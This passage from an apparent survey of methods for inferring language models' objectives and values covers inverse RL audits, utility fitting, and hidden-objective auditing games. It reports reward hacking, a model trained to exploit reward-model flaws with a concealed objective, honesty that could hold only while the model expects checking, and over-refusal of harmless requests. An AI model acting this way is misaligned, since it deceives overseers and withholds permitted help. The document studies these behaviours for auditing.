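When a developer trained two reward models on the same preferences, the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated whether such differences come from the language model a developer starts with.

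They used the same ten reward models, 54 versions of the question and 263 words that psychologists had classified. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the models weren't just giving certain words high scores in every context. The two groups differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words in Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in Llama-based models.

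The same difference was present in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words, both before and after their makers trained them to follow instructions. To look beyond the chosen words, the researchers used the token reward from direct preference optimisation, with Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the trained one. If a token has probability p under Gemma and q under Llama, its reward is log(q/p), up to a scale and a constant. Taken alone, this number is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by the average probability:

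score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.48, while one whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ scores almost nothing, despite the thousandfold increase. In a comparison of a small Gemma model with a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

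Published reward models may differ in how developers trained them as well as in their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They used each model to score the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few thousand steps, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

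Training tends to leave a reward at its initial value if no comparison tests it, as with the shared steps a and b in the earlier example. Few preference datasets include choices between love and freedom, so how the reward model ranks them depends largely on the starting network.

In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions shrank as the data grew, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The source of the data made little difference. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family of language models, favoured communion even more than the Gemma ones, and they still differed from both other families after 100,000 comparisons.

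A published pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had added a penalty to preserve the network's ability to generate text, and this penalty may also have preserved the base model's values. The researchers' own training method could have a similar effect, since it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns only a small correction to them. The amount of data needed to remove an inherited preference may therefore depend on both the training method and the base model.

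## Inferring what a trained agent is optimising

Reading a reward model shows what developers rewarded a language model for, but the trained model may pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Outsiders also often can't inspect the reward model. Some researchers therefore apply inverse reinforcement learning to the trained model itself. They treat its outputs as demonstrations, infer a reward that would explain them, and interpret that reward. To test the method, they usually train a model on a known reward, infer a reward from the model's outputs, and compare the two rewards.

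### Inferring a reward for avoiding toxic language

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, on a known reward, the negative of a toxicity classifier's score. They then fitted a reward of the form w·h + b, where h is the original model's hidden state for a text. Each fitting step compared non-toxic texts, which represented the trained model's behaviour, with toxic texts, which represented the original model's. If x is the non-toxic text's reward minus the toxic text's, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative, so wrong rankings count double.

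The inferred reward correctly classified 84.2% of held-out comments as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Both figures are slightly higher than the original classifier's. The inferred rewards therefore detect toxicity well, but they are not exact copies of the classifier, since an exact copy would have had the same accuracy.

The set-up also made the learner's task much easier by using knowledge of the training goal to select its data. In a simpler demonstration, where the models completed short sentences with an adjective, the researchers kept only the trained model's non-toxic outputs and the original model's toxic ones. An auditor who didn't already suspect that the training was about toxicity couldn't have sorted the outputs this way.

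As a second test, the researchers trained the original models on the inferred rewards. The original smaller model had a 12.4% chance of producing toxic text, compared with 6.7% after training on the known reward and 6.2% after training on the inferred one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The close match for the larger model is only weak evidence that the inferred reward is accurate, because training on the known reward had hardly changed the model's behaviour.

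Fitting also produced many different reward functions. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward during fitting, and they show eight that detected toxicity about equally well but assigned quite different rewards. Some gave toxic texts large penalties, while others gave non-toxic texts large bonuses. The researchers see this variety as a strength, because each version could reflect a different human preference. But some of the differences don't change the preference. For example, a reward of 10 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text expresses the same preference as 0 and −10.

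### Concentrating on the pairs that the reward gets wrong

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), from the same group, tried to reduce this ambiguity. For each model they studied, they collected 20,000 pairs of completions, one from the original model and one from the model after training, and assumed the second was better. Their reward is the sum of a base part, which learns from every pair, and a correction part, which learns only from "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. The method applies a stricter standard to failures, such as requiring a larger gap between the two completions' rewards. An alternative version finds failures by checking the reward against toxicity labels.

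The researchers compared the results with the known reward using a simple STARC distance. They subtracted the mean from each set of rewards, divided by the sum of the absolute values, and added up the absolute differences, which gives a number from 0 to 2. They also measured how well each reward separated preferred texts from the others, using AUC and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. These are the results for maximum entropy IRL:

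| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all pairs equal | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from small or negative gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest to the known reward, but their table shows that it was the furthest away. It was, however, the best at separating the texts that the reward had made different.

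A likely reason is that the trained model's outputs differ from the original's in more ways than toxicity, so a method that tries harder to separate the two may pick up differences in style. The trained model also sometimes happens to produce the more toxic completion. An accurate reward would then rank the original model's completion higher, but the method treats this as a failure and pushes the reward towards the wrong ranking. The researchers prove that constraints from failures shrink the set of possible rewards, but adding any constraint does that, including a false one.

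The method helped in practice. When the researchers retrained a model on the inferred rewards, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% when they used standard IRL and 4% when they used the known reward.

### Keeping a range of candidate rewards

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. The reward is again a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state. Each weight starts with a normal prior centred on zero, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the trained model's completion has the higher reward. The researchers split the data into five rounds and use the distribution from each round as the prior for the next.

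With toxicity as the known objective, the average inferred reward was higher for the trained model's completion in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. In a similar test with a helpfulness model as the known reward, the figure was about 73% for both models.

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by adding up the logarithms of the weights' variances. This total fell from −196 after one round of fitting to −897 after five, while accuracy barely changed (about 76% and 75%). The hidden state of this Llama model has 2,048 entries, so with one weight per entry, the typical standard deviation fell by only about 16%. Bou and colleagues nevertheless take the fall in the total as strong evidence that the procedure identifies the reward.

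The total can also fall while the ambiguity remains. The plausible weights lay along a ridge for the earlier driver, whose delays and hard braking always went together. Bou and colleagues' approximation can't represent a ridge because it treats the weights as independent. With enough data on that driver, it would settle on a single point of the ridge with almost no uncertainty, although the true weights were far from it. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that when judges are biased towards long responses, more judgements make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias.

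Retraining provides better evidence that the later rounds helped. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", a clear case of reward hacking. Models trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the known reward. Accuracy on pairs had barely shown this difference.

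The distribution is also meant to reveal when the reward relies on a shortcut. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs. The variance of the reward identified them with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward and at most 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. But the variance is

Var[R] = Σᵢ σᵢ²φᵢ²

where φᵢ is a text's value for feature i and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that feature's weight. It therefore rises whenever a text has unusually large feature values, whether or not the reward responds to the keyword. This also explains most of the 0.989 correlation that the researchers found between the variance and a text's distance from the training data. The probe detects unusual inputs, which is useful, but an analyst still has to find out whether there is a shortcut.

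The reward is linear, but nobody can interpret its weights because the entries of a hidden state aren't labelled with what they represent. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a method that restricts the reward to a small set of named features chosen by the user. The method learns from human demonstrations, but an auditor could apply the same restriction when studying a model's outputs, though they might leave out an important feature.

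### A reward made from two policies

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, assume that the trained model π_E is the best possible policy for a reward R with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. This is the assumption behind direct preference optimisation, so the reward for a response y to a prompt x has the same form as before:

R(x, y) = β log[π_E(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

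Apart from the last term, which depends only on the prompt, the reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplied the response's probability. With β = 1, a response whose probability rose from 0.02 to 0.06 gets log 3, or 1.10, and one whose probability fell from 0.04 to 0.02 gets log 0.5, or −0.69.

The method estimates this quantity from samples alone. It gives a network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and trains the network to identify which came from the trained model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given response is the trained model's is proportional to π_E/π₀, so the network's best possible scores are the logarithms of this ratio, plus any number that depends only on the prompt.

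To test the method, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models. The rank correlation between inferred and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives it as at least 0.89. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers then trained the original model on the inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred its responses to the audited model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

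An SAE then splits the inferred reward into features. Its training adds a penalty for reconstruction errors that change the reward, which reduces the unexplained remainder described in the previous section. To find features responsible for reward hacking, the researchers collect examples of it and look for features whose contribution to the reward in those examples is at least two standard deviations above usual. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features. Based on GPT-4o's descriptions, these fall into four groups, which are padding, repetition, unnecessary caveats and wordy elaboration.

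The total contribution of the suspicious features detected hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the known reward model's score. Penalising such features in an overcautious model reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method first needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking, which makes it less useful for problems that nobody has anticipated.

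### What the inferred reward adds

For any two models that can produce the same responses, the formula yields a reward that perfectly explains the difference between them. If a fault in the training code made a model overuse semicolons, the formula would give semicolons a positive reward, and the fit would be just as good as if using semicolons were the model's objective. The reward therefore contains the same information as a complete description of how the model's behaviour changed, and a good fit is no evidence that the model has an objective.

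Beigi and colleagues reply that they want a reward that "faithfully explains" the change in behaviour and that they can divide into features and edit, so they don't need to recover the original one. In their comparison, direct preference optimisation reproduced the trained model slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1%. But its reward exists only as a ratio of the models' probabilities, while theirs is a separate network that an analyst can analyse directly.

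This is a fair defence of the method as a tool. A reader couldn't use a table of probabilities for billions of possible responses, while a short summary such as "training rewarded unnecessary caveats" suggests a fix. The method also works when the auditor can sample from the models but can't see their probabilities. However, this defence doesn't show that the trained model represents the reward or would keep pursuing it in new situations.

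Comparing inferred rewards with the training reward can't show this either. A perfect method applied to the CoinRun agent would infer a reward that differs from the game's, because the agent wasn't pursuing the coin. Agreement with the training reward counts as success in the experiments above, so those experiments test the methods only on models that learned roughly what their developers intended. When the two rewards differ, the researchers can't tell whether the method failed or the model learned something else.

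### Reading values from choices

Another approach is to ask a model to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred. The researchers asked each question in both orders and fitted a *utility*, a number for how much the model values an outcome, using the formula

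P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²) )

If each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ², the probability that the agent chooses x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x has mean 1, y has mean 0, and both variances are 0.5, the agent should choose x about 84% of the time. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, except that some outcomes can have more variable utilities than others.

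The fit was better for more capable models. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

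OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N lives in each country. Because the curve is logarithmic, a small preference can produce a large ratio. If a is 0.1 for both countries, a rate of ten to one requires a difference in utility of only 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. If the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, the model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life just 59% of the time. The ratio could therefore come from a slight but consistent bias rather than a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one, though such a bias would still be troubling.

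Later papers question how stable these preferences are. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), they persist across changes of form, including translation into seven languages and different labels for the options, but can change with the context in which a model is deployed. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) sampled many phrasings of each question instead of one and found important inconsistencies in models' moral preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the outcomes and checked whether preferences moved consistently in one direction, as they should when, for example, a harm becomes steadily more severe. It found models to be "substantially less coherent than earlier work suggests".

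These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles, because a model can rank 500 fixed descriptions consistently and still respond erratically when someone changes a detail. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that a model's answers "swing" when researchers repeat a question, so a distribution describes its values better than a point does. But it also reports that the distributions of advanced models are concentrated around a similar core.

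A more serious problem is that outcomes with high fitted utility may not motivate the model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave models ordinary writing tasks, including essays, translations and summaries of grant proposals. They offered outcomes with high fitted utility as a reward for good work, and had other models judge the quality without knowing what had been offered. They conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes work as incentives or affect behaviour elsewhere. We would have similar doubts about a person who said they would love a holiday but made no effort to earn one. However, a model might also ignore the offer because it doesn't believe it.

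### Weighing honesty against kindness

Fitting a utility to every outcome produces a long list of numbers. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted only a few, using a model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech. Someone has baked a cake and asks an expert what it tasted like. The expert would give it between one and five stars and has eight possible replies, four descriptions and their negations. The value of a reply u for a true rating s is

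U(u) = ω_inf log P(s|u) + ω_soc E[stars|u] + ω_pre log P(φ|u)

The first term is high if the listener can work out the true rating from the reply, and the second is high if the reply makes the listener think the cake did well. The third is high if the reply makes the speaker seem to balance honesty and kindness in proportion φ, where 1 means all honesty and 0 means all kindness. The speaker chooses a reply with probability proportional to exp(αU), where α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best one.

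Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" has an 80% chance of inferring this and guesses 1.2 stars on average, compared with 30% and 2.5 stars for "not amazing". If we ignore concern for appearances, a speaker with weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness values "terrible" at 0.20 and "not amazing" at −0.09, and is more likely to say "terrible". With equal weights, the values are 0.49 and 0.65, so the speaker is more likely to say "not amazing".

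Murthy and colleagues gave the same scenarios to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and inferred the weights from their replies. Instructing the models to be informative raised the inferred weight on information, and instructing them to make someone feel good lowered φ sharply. These changes help check the method because the researchers knew what they had asked for. The models reacted more strongly to the instructions than people do. When a model had no such instructions, letting it reason briefly before answering raised φ by about 0.23, meaning it tried to appear more honest.

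The researchers also trained eight versions of open models, one for each combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two training methods, and fitted the weights at intervals during training. The fitted weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and differences between the base models persisted regardless of dataset or method. This agrees with the finding that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they start from.

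The weights have clear meanings only if the formula describes how the models choose. On held-out data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, a weak baseline. The three goals come from studies of people, and Murthy and colleagues accept that other goals may describe language models better. If a model avoids "terrible" because the word is rare in its training data, the fitted weights will still indicate concern for the baker's feelings.

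### Behaving as if

An agent may behave as if it maximised a reward without representing that reward anywhere, which is a difficulty for every method in this section. Water flowing downhill behaves as if it were minimising its height, but it has no aim and would not climb over a ridge to reach a deeper valley. Training could similarly give a language model thousands of separate habits that together look like a preference for non-toxic text. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument from earlier also applies here, because the agent's behaviour is equally consistent with a planner that ignores its reward.

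An agent's real objective may differ from the inferred one but agree with it in the data. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end explain the agent's movements equally well, however many of those levels an observer watches. Similarly, a language model that is honest because it values honesty can produce the same transcripts as one that is honest because it expects someone to check, until the model believes that nobody is checking.

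An as-if reward can still be useful for prediction. An engineer can calculate where water will go by treating it as if it sought the lowest point nearby, and an auditor who wants to know how a model will answer familiar kinds of questions may need nothing more. Whether the model actually has an objective matters when circumstances change. A model with an objective may find new ways to achieve it, or resist a change that threatens it, while a model with only a collection of habits is more likely to fail in unrelated ways.

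Evidence from inside the model could help decide between these possibilities. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's hidden state. For large models, the probes accounted for choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it to choose. A probe might detect that a description sounds pleasant, for example. A stronger test would be to change that part of the hidden state and see whether the choices change.

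Asking the model is another option, but its answers may not match what it does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the tendencies implicit in models' decisions with those the models report, and cites earlier work that found large differences between stated and revealed preferences.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover an objective deliberately hidden in a language model. *LocusRL* (2026) lists this kind of audit alongside the Alignment Auditor and IR³, but the investigators had a harder task because nobody told them what sort of objective to look for. The researchers taught the model about a set of invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit flaws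 it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. One team is too few to show that replies alone can never be enough, but the result fits the limits of inferring rewards from outputs. A reward fitted to this model's replies might assign positive weights to chocolate in recipes and to several other quirks. To infer the hidden objective from those weights, an analyst would have to realise that the quirks were all things that reward models are said to like, which is not a feature that an ordinary list would include.

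Access to a model's internals can also show whether a suspected feature causes the behaviour. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives in each of two models: promoting an invented dessert, defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They subtracted the part of each model's hidden states that could be explained by features shared with other models, then trained an SAE on the remainder. The resulting features were 5 to 22 times as active when the model expressed the planted objective as in ordinary answers. Suppressing them strongly enough removed the behaviour completely.

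This is much better evidence of a cause than a fitted reward can provide. But the researchers trained each SAE on transcripts in which the objective was already visible. An auditor without prompts that bring out the behaviour would have to find some first.
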